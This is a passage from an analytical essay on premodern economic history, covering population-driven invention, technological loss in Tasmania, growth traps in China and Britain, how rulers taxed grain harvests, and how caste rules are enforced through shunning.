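Average growth rates over long periods fit the formula. World population grew by less than 0.001 per cent a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037 per cent from then to the year 1, and by 0.073 per cent from the year 1 to 1600. The formula is much less accurate over shorter periods. Starting from 170 million people in the year 1, it predicts about 1.5 billion by the year 1000, when the actual number was about 265 million. Kremer concedes that the simplest version of the estimate relies heavily on the most recent data, but the relationship still holds, though less closely, when the long early periods get more weight.

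The data are also poor. Most of them come from the McEvedy and Jones atlas that Guinnane criticised, and the figures before 10,000 BC come from Edward Deevey, who, as Hanson (2000) points out, cites no other sources for his estimates. But the conclusion that growth accelerated does not depend on the details. If population had always grown at even 0.073 per cent a year, the 170 million people alive in the year 1 would have descended from a single couple about 25,000 years earlier, and humans are far older than that.

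### Regions that the sea separated

Kremer's other test compares regions that were cut off from each other. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world, which then had almost no contact until about 1500. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced further in the larger regions.

| Region | Land, million km² | People around 1500 | People per km² |
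|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

In 1500, larger regions had more advanced technology. The Old World, the largest, was ahead of the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. The mainland Australians hunted and gathered, and the Tasmanians had the simplest tools. If size made no difference, the chance of these four regions falling into this order would be 1 in 24. Flinders Island is smaller still, at 680 square kilometres, and its last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

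The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only four regions, and they differed in more than size. Eurasia had more plants and animals worth domesticating, which Ashraf and Galor used to predict early farming, so it might have led even with no more inventors than anywhere else. Kremer's equation also fits the numbers only loosely. It matches the Old World's density in 1500 only if g/α is more than six times the value estimated from world population, and it then predicts only about a sixth of the Americas' actual density. The comparison is decent evidence that large connected regions advanced faster, but much weaker evidence for Kremer's equation.

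### How a small society can lose techniques

People sometimes stop making things their ancestors made, but in Kremer's basic equation, technology can accumulate and never shrink. When Europeans reached Tasmania, its people had about two dozen kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape, a Tasmanian site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools in layers from 7,000 years ago, and one for every fifteen in layers from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools had disappeared by about 3,500 years ago.

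Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that isolation caused the losses. In Henrich's model, each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Copies are typically worse than the original by an amount a, but they vary, with a spread b, and a few learners do better than their teacher through luck or experiment. The more people try, the better the best of them is likely to be. With N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

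−a + b × (0.577 + ln N)

Skill therefore improves only if N is larger than e^(a/b − 0.577). For a difficult craft, where a is eight times b, the threshold is about 1,700 learners. Henrich estimates the Tasmanian pool of learners at about 800, after leaving out children, the old and whichever sex did not practise the craft, so the difficult craft would decay. An easier craft, where a is five times b, needs only about 80 learners and would keep improving. This could explain why Tasmanian stone tools became slightly finer while the bone tools disappeared.

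Henrich argues that a harsh climate doesn't explain the Tasmanians' simpler technology. Tierra del Fuego was colder and had similar food, yet its people used bows, nets, harpoons and sewn bark canoes. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and the example. They argue that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. The Tasmanians kept weaving baskets and building seaworthy canoes, which are harder to make. The model also assumes that learners seek out the best practitioner, whereas children in small societies learn largely from their parents. Six of eight studies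 that compared population with rival explanations, such as the risk of food shortage, found no effect of population on the complexity of tools or culture.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the model needs only some learners to copy the best some of the time. Learning from parents slows the change but does not change the threshold. They add that the relevant number is how many people share information, which a census of one tribe does not measure, and that larger groups accumulate more skill in laboratory experiments. These are good answers about the theory, but they left Tasmania for a separate paper, and on the present evidence it is a weak example. Tonga may be a better one. *Early cessation of ceramic production for ancestral Polynesian society in Tonga* reports that the first settlers there made decorated pots, but their descendants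 simplified the pottery and then stopped making it, for no apparent reason.

In an empire of a hundred million people, this would probably matter little for ploughing or spinning, which millions practised, but it could matter for a craft that only a few families knew. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword* simulated toolmaking and found that large populations with specialised guilds could hold more techniques than those without them, but small populations with guilds kept techniques less well.

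### Stagnation that ends itself

Kremer's equations imply that stagnation cannot last in a large society. Productivity growth rises with population, but the number of children people can have limits how fast population can grow. Productivity must therefore eventually grow faster than population, and income per head then rises.

Before that point income creeps upward, because people raise larger families only when they are a little better off. In the English estimates, population growth rises by 0.09 per unit of log income. At that rate, a population growing by 0.9 per cent a decade, the formula's figure for the year 1, needs an income about 10 per cent above the level at which it would hold steady. One growing by 4.7 per cent a decade, the figure for 1800, needs an income about 70 per cent above that level. Income would therefore have risen by roughly half in eighteen centuries, or 0.6 per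 cent per generation. Applying English behaviour to the whole world is crude, but it shows that growth can accelerate continuously and still be too slow for anyone living through it to notice.

In *Population, Technology, and Growth* (2000), Galor and Weil built the best-known model of this kind. Their approach became known as unified growth theory because one set of equations covers the Malthusian centuries, the take-off and modern growth. In the model, a growing population slowly speeds up invention. Once techniques change quickly enough, schooling becomes more valuable, since educated people cope better with new methods. Parents then have fewer children and educate them more. These children go on to invent more, and population growth no longer cancels the gains in income per person. *Biogeography and Economic Development* (2002) treats this switch from the number of children to their education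 as the key step.

Productivity growth in England began around 1600, but richer families did not start having fewer children until late in the nineteenth century. Smaller families can help explain why incomes kept rising after that, but not how the growth began.

Not all models make the take-off inevitable. *A Pomeranzian Growth Theory of the Great Divergence* (Aoki, 2022) describes an economy that can stagnate indefinitely. Everyone farms, and families make cloth and tools at home in their spare time. Manufacturing improves only when some people do it full time, because farmers working at home rarely exchange what they learn. Better farming only increases the number of farmers. A sudden increase in land ends the stagnation by freeing workers from the fields. This increase represents British coal, which replaced firewood, and imports of cotton, sugar and timber from the Americas, the two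 factors that the historian Kenneth Pomeranz emphasised. A plague that kills many people has a similar but weaker effect.

The trap's logic is sound, but its starting point is unrealistic. More than 40 per cent of England's workers were already outside agriculture in 1400, so a complete lack of full-time manufacturers cannot have held England back.

### The high-level equilibrium trap

Mark Elvin, a historian of China, proposed a different kind of trap, the "high-level equilibrium trap", in *The Pattern of the Chinese Past* (1973). He argued that by the later dynasties, Chinese farmers were getting nearly as much from each field as premodern methods allowed, which made the equilibrium "high-level". Further population growth used up the surplus. Labour became cheap while timber, metal, cotton and draught animals became expensive, so it made sense for employers to save materials and hire more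 workers.

A spinning machine that replaces two workers and costs 100 a year in repairs and interest would save its owner 20 a year if each worker earned 60. If each earned 40, the owner would lose 20 a year, and more as wood and iron became more expensive. Elvin thought good markets further weakened the incentive to invent. When one province ran short of something, merchants could bring it cheaply by water from another, which was quicker than inventing a machine.

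Kremer argues that a larger population has more ideas, and Elvin that it can make ideas less profitable to use, so both can be right. Kremer's paper allows for something like Elvin's effect by letting each person's inventiveness depend on income. In Qing China the population tripled while income fell by about 40 per cent. Total invention would still have risen unless each person's inventiveness fell by more than two thirds, so inventiveness would have to depend on more than about the square of income. That dependence is strong, but not absurd if poor families could not afford to experiment.

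### Productivity in Europe and China

Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, estimate the growth of total factor productivity, which can be used to test both accounts. This is the part of output growth left after subtracting the weighted growth of labour, skills, capital and land. In China between the 1690s and the 1840s, for example, output grew by 0.40 per cent a year, while labour grew by 0.70 per cent, skills by 0.45, capital by 0.40 and land by 0.27. With labour weighted at 0.4 and the others at 0.2 each, inputs together grew by about 0.50 per cent a year, so productivity fell by 0.10 per cent a year.

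Skills are the least reliable part of the calculation. Broadberry and Zhai measure them by years of schooling in Britain and by the number of book titles in China, which is a very indirect guide to what farmers and weavers knew. The last column below repeats the calculation assuming that skills grew in line with population.

| Place and period | Population | Productivity | Productivity, constant skills per head |
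|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1340s–1400s | −1.28 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Britain, 1450s–1640s | 0.53 | −0.19 | −0.04 |
| Britain, 1640s–1690s | −0.05 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Britain, 1690s–1830s | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Holland, 1540s–1620s | 1.05 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| China, 980s–1120s | 0.87 | 0.13 | −0.04 |
| China, 1400s–1620s | 0.32 | −0.18 | 0.03 |
| China, 1620s–1690s | −0.01 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| China, 1690s–1840s | 0.70 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
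| Yangzi Delta, 1400s–1620s | 0.35 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Yangzi Delta, 1620s–1690s | −0.48 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Yangzi Delta, 1690s–1840s | 0.40 | −0.13 | −0.12 |

*Growth in per cent a year*

Productivity estimates for some periods depend heavily on whether skills per head are held constant. Taken literally, the published British figures imply that productivity was about a third lower in the 1640s than in the 1340s, which is hard to believe and conflicts with the flat trend that Bouscasse and colleagues found. With skills per head held constant, productivity was about a tenth higher in the 1640s than in the 1340s. The same change removes the Song rise and the Ming decline in China, but the growth in Britain and Holland, the rise during the transition from Ming to Qing and the fall under the Qing all remain.

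Elvin's argument fits the episodes of population loss. After the Black Death made labour scarce, English clothmakers adopted water-powered fulling mills, which beat and thickened woollen cloth, and productivity rose. Productivity also rose in China when war killed about a quarter of the population in the seventeenth century, and it fell as the population recovered. Other periods don't fit. Holland had its best decades while its population was growing by more than 1 per cent a year. From the 1690s to the 1830s, Britain's population grew slightly faster than China's and its farmland per head shrank faster, yet British productivity rose and Chinese productivity fell. The Yangzi Delta was about as rich as Britain and the Netherlands until around 1700, so its labour can hardly have been cheap enough to rule out machines before then. Cheap labour probably worsened stagnation in Qing China, but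 it cannot have been the general cause.

Kremer's formula fails when applied to single countries, since China had many times Britain's population throughout. Kremer expected this, noting that Belgium is richer than Zaire because its people can use techniques that others invented, so the formula applies only to whole regions whose people exchange ideas. This defence is reasonable, but it means the theory cannot explain why growth took off in Britain rather than the Yangzi Delta.

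Part of the answer may be that g, the number of ideas per person, changed. The economist Justin Lin, whose argument Broadberry and Zhai discuss, distinguished invention by experience from invention by experiment. A farmer who notices that one plant ripens early is inventing by experience. A country with more farmers makes more of these chance discoveries, which favoured China. Chinese smelters were already using coke in the eleventh century. Deliberate experiment lets a few thousand people test more possibilities than millions would come across at work. Counts of famous scientists grew much faster in Britain than in China from the seventeenth century onwards. Britain also had many people who could turn ideas into working machines, since about one teenage boy in ten started a fee-paying apprenticeship in the eighteenth century.

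The fall in productivity under the Qing need not mean that people forgot techniques, since they may have used the same techniques less efficiently. Broadberry and Zhai cite evidence that China's regional grain markets were becoming less integrated.

### A resting point or very slow growth?

For the world as a whole, stagnation meant very slow growth. Population growth could not have accelerated over thousands of years without better techniques for feeding people, and Kremer objects to any theory that treats the invention of the wheel, the plough and the compass as stagnation. Even in Ming and Qing China, grain yields rose by about 0.09 per cent a year.

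China's measured productivity did not accelerate over nine centuries, and nothing in the evidence suggests that an industrial revolution was about to begin there in 1840, so we can't assume that every society was heading for one. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (DeLong 2019), a blog post named after Kremer's paper, considers whether the old empires would have lasted more or less for ever if Britain had not industrialised. DeLong's answer to this "gunpowder empire" scenario was "perhaps not". Kremer's model supports that answer for a connected world with a growing population, because people somewhere in it would have kept inventing.

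The model gives this result only if g stays above zero. If g is zero, the model becomes purely Malthusian, as Kremer remarks in a footnote. A larger population would not help, because each additional person would add no new ideas. Whether people had run out of ideas or rulers had kept them from using any, stagnation would last until ideas came from somewhere else, such as a foreign country or AI.

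## How rulers collected the surplus

Population growth and slow invention would have kept most people poor even in a society of equals. In the long-lived hierarchies, rulers also took part of every harvest from people who wanted to keep it. The rulers lived on the surplus, the output beyond what producers need to maintain themselves.

### Taxation in a Malthusian economy

In the Malthusian model, a tax eventually leaves a country with fewer farmers who are no poorer than before, and the wage equation shows how many fewer. Suppose a ruler takes a share τ of all output. With A for productivity, Z for land and L for labour, as before, a worker keeps

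(1 − τ) × (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α

The population holds steady only when this equals the subsistence wage W*. Solving for L gives the untaxed population multiplied by

(1 − τ)^(1/α)

With a 20 per cent tax and α equal to 0.5, this is 0.8 squared, so the population shrinks to 64 per cent of its untaxed size.

The same formula holds if farmers own their land. A million farmers might harvest a million measures of grain a year, one each, which is just enough to keep their numbers steady. A tax collector then starts to take a fifth. Each farmer now keeps 0.8 of a measure, so deaths exceed births. As the population falls, each remaining farmer has more land to work. The population settles at 640,000 farmers, who grow 800,000 measures, or 1.25 each. They pay 0.25 and keep one measure, the same as before the tax, and the ruler collects 160,000 measures a year.

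The first taxpayers do become poorer, and their descendants stay poorer for a long time. If the population takes 160 years to close half the gap to its new equilibrium, as the faster of the two English responses implied, then after 160 years farmers are still 11 per cent below subsistence. The slow adjustment also gives rulers a reason to overtax. Long-run revenue is highest when τ equals α, which here means taking half the harvest. At higher rates the loss of farmers eventually outweighs the larger share, but a king who expects to reign for twenty years would hardly notice that loss.

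These results assume that the tax is a fixed share of output, that it changes neither how hard people work nor how they farm, that nobody can escape it by moving, and that the ruler gives nothing back. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, point out that a ruler who keeps bandits away might leave the population larger than it would otherwise be. If bandits had been taking 30 per cent of the harvest, a ruler who stopped them and took 20 per cent would raise the equilibrium population by 31 per cent. The formula also counts only the farmers. The 160,000 measures could feed up to 160,000 soldiers and servants, and with that many the total population would fall by 20 per cent instead of 36. Mayshar, Moav and Neeman (2012), in *Transparency, Appropriability and the Early State*, assume that the elite spent its food on servants and luxuries and did not become more numerous.

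The example also casts doubt on a common account of how hierarchies began. Adam Smith, and later the archaeologist Gordon Childe and the geographer Jared Diamond, held that farming produced more food than farmers needed, and that this surplus made kings and priests possible. But in a Malthusian economy, population growth would have absorbed the extra food. The million farmers in the example had no surplus until the tax created one, after which each produced a quarter of a measure more than he needed.

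### Why grain was easier to tax

If rulers could create a surplus by taking food from farmers, they needed food that was easy to find and transport. Wheat, rice and maize ripen within a short period, and farmers then store them for most of the year, so a collector can find them. These grains also contain a lot of energy for their weight and keep well on a journey. Farmers can leave cassava, a root crop, in the ground until they want it, and it rots soon after they dig it up. A cassava farmer may therefore have plenty of food but little that a distant king could use.

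Mayshar, Moav and Pascali tested whether hierarchy depended on growing cereals or on having productive land. They first used the *Ethnographic Atlas*, an anthropological database that mostly describes societies in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. It ranks political organisation on five levels, from villages with no higher authority to large states. Among 952 of these societies, those that mainly grew cereals ranked 0.7 levels higher on average than the others.

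That comparison could mislead, because a state might have made its subjects grow cereals. The researchers therefore used an instrumental variable, the calories per hectare that cereals could yield in the local climate minus those that roots and tubers could yield. A government can't change its climate, so any link between this difference and hierarchy should reflect the effect of crops on politics. By this method, growing cereals raised a society's level of hierarchy by about 1.2 steps, roughly the distance from a large chiefdom to a state. The productivity of the land had no clear effect after they controlled for cereals. In a much smaller sample of 56 societies, cereal growing was also associated with heavier taxes.

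Cook, Duprey and colleagues (2023) replicated the study in *The Origin of the State*. They reproduced its main table, but the result from the *Atlas* proved fragile when they varied the method. When they capped the highest 3 per cent of values for the cereal advantage, one of the main estimates fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. Among societies that farmed, those that relied more on farming were more hierarchical, whether they grew cereals or tubers. When they controlled for climate in every step of one analysis, productive land predicted hierarchy but cereals didn't.

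Cook and colleagues did not re-examine the study's other datasets, one of which covers 151 present-day countries from 1000 to 1950. After Columbus, maize, cassava, potatoes and sweet potatoes reached the Old World, and wheat and rice reached the Americas, which changed the advantage of cereals in most places. Where that advantage rose by one standard deviation, an index of government that runs from 0 to 1 rose by 0.19. Land productivity again made no clear difference.

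However, most of the effect appeared during the sixteenth century, even though Mayshar and colleagues date the adoption of American crops in Europe and Africa to the seventeenth. European conquest might explain part of the effect, since leaving out the periods when countries were colonies reduced the estimate by about a third.

The archaeological comparison goes back further. The researchers divided the world's land into squares of one degree of latitude and longitude, mapped the wild relatives of modern crops, and compared this map with a list of Old World cities founded before AD 400. Where only wild cereals were available, 21 per cent of squares had a city on the list. Elsewhere, including places with both wild cereals and wild roots, the figure was 1.3 per cent. Other advantages of the Near East and the Mediterranean may explain part of the difference, and no list of controls can cover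 all of them.

Two cases make the mechanism more plausible. When the sweet potato reached New Guinea in the seventeenth century, harvests and population rose substantially, but the highlands remained divided among warring tribes. During the Dutch wars of the sixteenth century, villagers on the Spanish army's route found that soldiers would empty barns of grain but would not stop to dig up potatoes.

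Grain probably made taxation easier. It is less certain that crops alone decided where states arose, or that productive land had no effect. *The Origins of States*, a blog post on research by David Schönholzer and Pieter François, reports their view that states tended to form in rich environments that people could not easily leave, and that the type of crop did not determine whether they formed.

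Wheat may still be easier to tax in one place than in another. *Crop cycles and hierarchy* (2022) compares a district where everything ripens at once with one where harvests are staggered. Officials can assess the first in a single visit, but they must keep returning to the second. They also need a record of who has paid. *State formation across cultures and the role of grain* (2025) finds that writing was more likely to emerge in societies that already raised taxes. This fits the idea that people adopted writing to keep tax records, though some of the samples are small.

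### What a ruler could know about a harvest

When a farmer delivers little grain, the ruler may not know whether the farmer had bad luck or was idle. The transparency of production is how well the ruler can tell how much the farmer could have produced. In *Geography, Transparency, and Institutions*, Mayshar, Moav and Neeman (2017) built a model in which transparency determines both how much a ruler collects and how securely farmers hold their land.

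Each farmer works one plot and chooses whether to work hard. The year is good with probability p, and the harvest is large only if the year is good and the farmer works hard. The ruler sees the harvest and a signal about the year, such as the height of a river, but not the farmer's effort or the true conditions. The signal is right with probability q. At q = 0.5 it is no better than a coin toss, and at q = 1 it is always right.

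The ruler can encourage work in two ways. One is a bonus for a large harvest, on top of a basic allowance that feeds the farmer until the next one. The other is to evict a farmer who delivers a small harvest when the signal indicates a good year. An honest farmer, meaning one who worked hard, loses the plot if the year was in fact bad and the signal was wrong. The probability of that is

(1 − p) × (1 − q)

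If half of all years are good, an honest farmer's annual risk is 0.25 at q = 0.5 and 0.05 at q = 0.9.

A badly informed ruler would not evict people at that rate, because eviction leaves land untended while the ruler finds and trains a replacement, and when the signal is poor, many of those evicted are good farmers. The ruler does better to leave everyone in place and rely on bonuses once accuracy falls below some level. Farmers then have something close to ownership, although no law grants it.

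Above that level, the threat of eviction becomes worth using. A farmer who fears losing his plot will work hard for a smaller bonus, because the plot provides a better living than he could find in town. In the researchers' example, four years in five are good, and each eviction loses the ruler the equivalent of two average harvests. A farmer needs 0.6 of an average harvest to live and work hard. Their formulas give the results below, with incomes as shares of an average harvest.

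| Accuracy of signal | Bonus in a good year | Honest farmer's yearly risk of eviction | Farmer's income | Ruler's income | Lost through evictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.84 | 0.125 | none | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0.044 | 3% | 0.635 | 0.305 | 0.060 |
| 0.90 | 0.041 | 2% | 0.633 | 0.327 | 0.040 |
| 1.00 | 0.037 | none | 0.629 | 0.371 | 0 |

Almost all of the farmer's loss comes when the ruler starts using eviction. After that, better information mostly helps the ruler by preventing mistakes. With perfect information, no honest farmer loses a plot, but everyone farms under the threat of eviction and earns less than under an ignorant ruler. In this sense, tenure becomes less secure as information improves, even though wrongful evictions become rarer.

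If the number of plots is fixed, this can be reconciled with the Malthusian model, in which farmers end up at subsistence whatever the ruler knows. Mayshar and colleagues suppose that farmers' surplus children move to towns, where wages are too low for them to raise enough children to replace themselves.

### Kings and governors

Kings had the same problem with the governors who collected for them, because no king could watch every field. A governor could keep part of a good harvest and tell the king that the year had been bad.

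Suppose a district yields 100 in tax in good years and 60 in bad ones, and half of all years are good. If the king cannot check which kind of year it was, he can get an honest report only by letting the governor keep the extra 40 in every good year. The king then receives 60 every year and never gains by dismissing the governor. If the king does know which kind of year it was, a governor who hides the 40 loses his post. If the governor values next year's income at three quarters of this year's, keeping the post is worth 24 to him, so the king needs to leave him only 16 in a good year to keep him honest. The king's average income rises from 60 to 72, and the governor's falls from 20 to 8.

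Where a local lord knows the fields well but the king knows very little about them, the model predicts that the farmers will be tenants, the lord powerful and the king weak.

### Egypt and the two Mesopotamias

Mayshar and colleagues apply the model to three regions between the late fourth and second millennia BC.

| Region | What local lords could see | What a distant king could see | Who held the land | Usual form of state |
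|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | A great deal | A great deal | The king in name, often temples and absentee owners in practice | One central state |
| Southern Mesopotamia | A great deal | Little | Temples and urban families | Rival city-states |
| Northern Mesopotamia | Little | Little | Many of the farmers themselves | Small city-states |

In Egypt the Nile flooded every summer, and farmers trapped the water in large basins behind dikes until it had soaked the soil. The height of the flood varied a good deal from year to year and was unpredictable, but anyone could see it, and it affected all the farmers in a basin in much the same way. Officials recorded flood levels as early as the third millennium BC and later measured them with riverside gauges called Nilometers. In the Middle Ages the government used the reading to calculate how much tax to expect. Mayshar and colleagues conjecture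 that the pharaohs did the same.

Other features of the valley made farmers easy to replace. The flood renewed the soil each year, so a short-term tenant could not exhaust it, and the fields in a basin were so alike that a newcomer had little to learn. The few surviving private leases ran for one year. Rulers could also revoke governors' posts, at least early in the Old Kingdom (the first long period of central rule, in the third millennium BC), and provincial towns were administrative centres with no walls and little wealth of their own. The evidence on ordinary tenancy is thinner, and much of it comes from villages between the Middle Ages and the nineteenth century, where the headman could reassign fields. Historians assume that the ancient practice was similar.

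Southern Mesopotamia, in what is now Iraq, also depended on rivers, but the Tigris and Euphrates were low in autumn, when crops needed water, and high in spring, when the crops were ripe. Farmers needed canals to bring water to the fields and to carry floods away from them. There was enough water for perhaps 8,000 to 12,000 of the 50,000 square kilometres of potential farmland. Whoever controlled a canal junction knew how much water each field had received and could cut off the supply. The powerful families of each city therefore had a strong hold over their sharecroppers.

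A conqueror from another city lacked this knowledge, so he needed the same families to keep collecting. Sargon of Akkad united the southern cities around 2350 BC and placed his own officials beside their traditional rulers, but the two groups struggled for power and his state broke up within two centuries. A second territorial state, ruled from the city of Ur, lasted about a century. A third, founded by Hammurabi of Babylon, weakened under his heirs and had collapsed by about 1600 BC.

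In the hills of northern Mesopotamia, crops depended on rain, which might fall on one valley and miss the next, so even a local lord could not easily tell whether a poor harvest was due to laziness or bad luck. Towns controlled the land within about five kilometres, and many families owned the fields they worked. Records from the city of Nuzi in the mid-second millennium BC show small farmers losing land to rich families through debt. Since owner-farming persisted anyway, Mayshar and colleagues infer that large estates were also breaking up, presumably because absentee owners found them hard to run.

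The pattern fits the model well, but it comes from only three regions, which also differed in other ways. Deserts protected Egypt from invaders and made it hard for peasants to flee. Boats could carry grain cheaply along the Nile, whereas northern rulers had to move it overland. Transparency also can't explain why Egypt's central rule broke down three times, since the Nile was as visible during those breakdowns as before them. At most, it explains why a central state was profitable enough to rebuild.

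Research on two other places, cited by Mayshar and colleagues, gives the theory some independent support. In medieval Germany, territories were larger where soil was more uniform, and so easier to assess, while soil productivity had no effect on their size. In eastern Congo, when the price of coltan rose, a single armed group tended to take control of each area that mined it, because the ore is bulky and easy to tax. A rise in the price of gold, which miners can hide, had no such effect.

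### What the model leaves out

The model assumes a ruler who already has a monopoly of force, and it includes no rivals or wars, as Mayshar and colleagues openly acknowledge. This omission matters because rulers spent much of their revenue on armies, and the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that the cost of war forced European rulers to build stronger states. Mayshar and colleagues reply that conquest is profitable only if the victor can keep collecting taxes afterwards. This plausibly explains why Sargon's conquests did not last, but it does not show what a ruler would do if a neighbour could attack or if overtaxed farmers could move to the neighbour's land.

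The ruler in the model also provides no services in return for taxes, although people may pay more willingly when they get something back. Not every ruler relied on harvests for revenue, either. The Independent Media Institute's *Scale raises the ceiling* (2026) describes a comparison of 31 premodern societies in which population size alone did not explain how far elites concentrated power. It also mattered whether government depended on broad taxes or on revenue that was easier to monopolise, such as income from mines and long-distance trade.

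Finally, in the model, geography fixes transparency, but real rulers worked hard to increase it, as the Ming and the Tokugawa did with their land surveys. Rulers could also limit their officials' private knowledge of any one place, as China did by moving officials between provinces. Modern states can see far more because employers record wages, and AI surveillance could reveal still more.

### How close rulers came to the maximum

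A poor society cannot be very unequal, because if the rich take too much, the poor die. *Pre-Industrial Inequality* (Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson, 2011) uses this limit to compare how much different elites took. It measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has it all. The Gini is highest when everyone except a tiny elite receives only the bare minimum for survival. If average income is μ and the minimum is s, the elite's share of all income is then 1 − s/μ, which is also the maximum Gini. The extraction ratio is the actual Gini divided by this maximum.

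The table applies the formula to some of the income estimates given earlier, using Maddison's minimum of $400 a year. The last column shows the extraction ratio each society would have with a Gini of 0.30, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Place and year | Income per head | Highest possible Gini | Extraction ratio at a Gini of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1750 | $573 | 0.30 | 99% |
| China, 1850 | $599 | 0.33 | 90% |
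| England, 1300 | $755 | 0.47 | 64% |
| Japan, 1846 | $903 | 0.56 | 54% |
| China, 1020 | $1,016 | 0.61 | 49% |
| Italy, 1300 | $1,482 | 0.73 | 41% |
| Great Britain, 1700 | $1,563 | 0.74 | 40% |

A level of inequality that left most people in Britain in 1700 well above the minimum would have left almost everyone in India with nothing to spare.

Milanovic and colleagues calculated the actual Gini for 28 societies from social tables, which list the size and average income of each class. An earlier version of the study, by Lindert, Milanovic and Williamson, covered societies from the Roman Empire in AD 14 to British India in 1947. According to Our World in Data's *How unequal were pre-industrial societies?* (2025), many of the societies were close to the maximum, while Holland and England moved away from it as they developed. Mughal India in 1750 had the highest extraction of all, according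 to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short notice of the paper.

The ratio depends heavily on the assumed minimum income. If people could survive on $300 instead of $400, India's highest possible Gini in 1750 rises from 0.30 to 0.48, and the ratio in the last column falls from 99 to 63 per cent. The ranking of societies is more reliable than any single figure.

A high extraction ratio also need not mean heavy taxes. In the Malthusian example, a 20 per cent tax left farmers with one measure each and raised output to 1.25 measures per farmer. If one measure is the bare minimum and the elite is tiny, both the actual and the highest possible Gini are 0.2, so the extraction ratio is 100 per cent. It would also be 100 per cent with a tax of 5 per cent or 50 per cent, because the population always adjusts until farmers are back at the minimum. A lower ratio may reflect restraint by the rulers,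 but it may also reflect late marriage or disease, either of which keeps the population steady at a higher income. A social table describes a single year, so it can't show whether the same families were at the top a century before.

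## How rank passed from one generation to the next

An elite can collect taxes for centuries while the families in it keep changing. But in Tokugawa Japan, manorial England and caste India, birth did much to determine rank. A samurai's son inherited his father's rank, as did a villein's. Most people in these societies ranked near the bottom and would presumably have preferred other rules. Armies partly explain why they obeyed, but many Indian villagers still enforce caste rules without an army forcing them to, even though the constitution outlawed those rules in 1950.

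### How shunning enforces a rule that nobody likes

In 1976 the economist George Akerlof proposed that caste could survive even if nobody wanted it. He wrote that breaking a caste taboo "changes the subsequent behaviour of uninvolved parties towards the caste-breakers", whereas a buyer in an ordinary market can deal with one seller without being treated differently by the others.

*One Kind of Power* (Basu 1986) models the argument as a small economy with an unpopular king. An example with three villagers shows how it works. A farmer has four sacks of grain, a weaver four bolts of cloth and a potter four pots. Each wants all three goods, and a villager's satisfaction is the three amounts multiplied together. If they trade freely, each ends up with 4/3 of every good and a satisfaction of 2.37. If the king demands one unit from each villager and gives nothing back, each ends up with one of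 every good after trading, and satisfaction falls to 1.

Suppose the villagers regard anyone who refuses to pay as disloyal, and anyone who trades with a disloyal person as disloyal too. If the farmer alone refuses, he keeps four sacks of grain but gets no cloth or pots. His satisfaction is 4 × 0 × 0, or zero, so he pays. The weaver might want to help him, but she expects the potter to shun her if she buys the farmer's grain. That would leave her without pots, also at zero, and would annoy the king. The potter would shun her for the same reason. The king's own punishment can be tiny. Basu adds that no king is needed, since the same expectations could make each villager waste one unit on a ritual that none of them enjoys.

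More generally, let n be what a person gains by breaking the rule, k the direct punishment and d the cost of being shunned. People obey if

n − k − d < 0

A rule-breaker who gains 10 but loses 2 to punishment and 15 to shunning by all the neighbours ends up 7 worse off. Without the punishment, they would still lose 5. The outcome depends on how many neighbours people expect to join the shunning. If the loss from shunning is proportional to the number who shun, people gain by breaking the rule when fewer than 8/15 of their neighbours, or 53 per cent, would shun them. The same village could therefore settle into full obedience or none. In *A Theory of Social Custom, of which Unemployment may be One Consequence*, Akerlof (1980) found more generally that a custom that disadvantages those who follow it can last if people who break it lose their reputation, but that a society without the custom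 can be just as stable.

Akerlof recognised that the arrangement can fail if people act as a group. If all three villagers refuse together, they get their 2.37 each. Basu replies that villagers may also count anyone who tries to organise a refusal as disloyal, so whoever speaks first takes the whole risk. Basu also imagines an outer province whose people want none of the inner province's goods. They can refuse the king together without losing any trade that matters to them, while the inner province goes on paying. An observer would call the outer people brave and the inner people servile, though both might have the same attitude to the king.

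### Boycotts and benefits in Indian villages

A mechanism close to Akerlof's still operates in Telangana, in southern India. For *Social Boycott*, Admankar (2026) interviewed 20 people whose villages had boycotted them. The dominant castes control unofficial committees, which grew out of caste councils and fix the prices of haircuts and laundry. When barbers and washermen tried to charge more, the committees told everyone to stop using them. When three caste groups refused to contribute to a temple, shopkeepers stopped selling them essentials until they paid. Villagers who had no part in the quarrel complied to avoid being targeted next. One woman, in a position like that of Basu's farmer, had to walk to another village every day for groceries.

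The Telangana cases fit Akerlof's model imperfectly. In his equilibrium, the threat of a boycott deters everyone from breaking the rule, so no boycott takes place, and the rule can last even if nobody profits from it. In Telangana, boycotts do take place, and the dominant castes get cheap laundry out of them. Admankar chose the villages for convenience and spoke only to victims, so the interviews can't show how common boycotts are or how often defiance succeeds.

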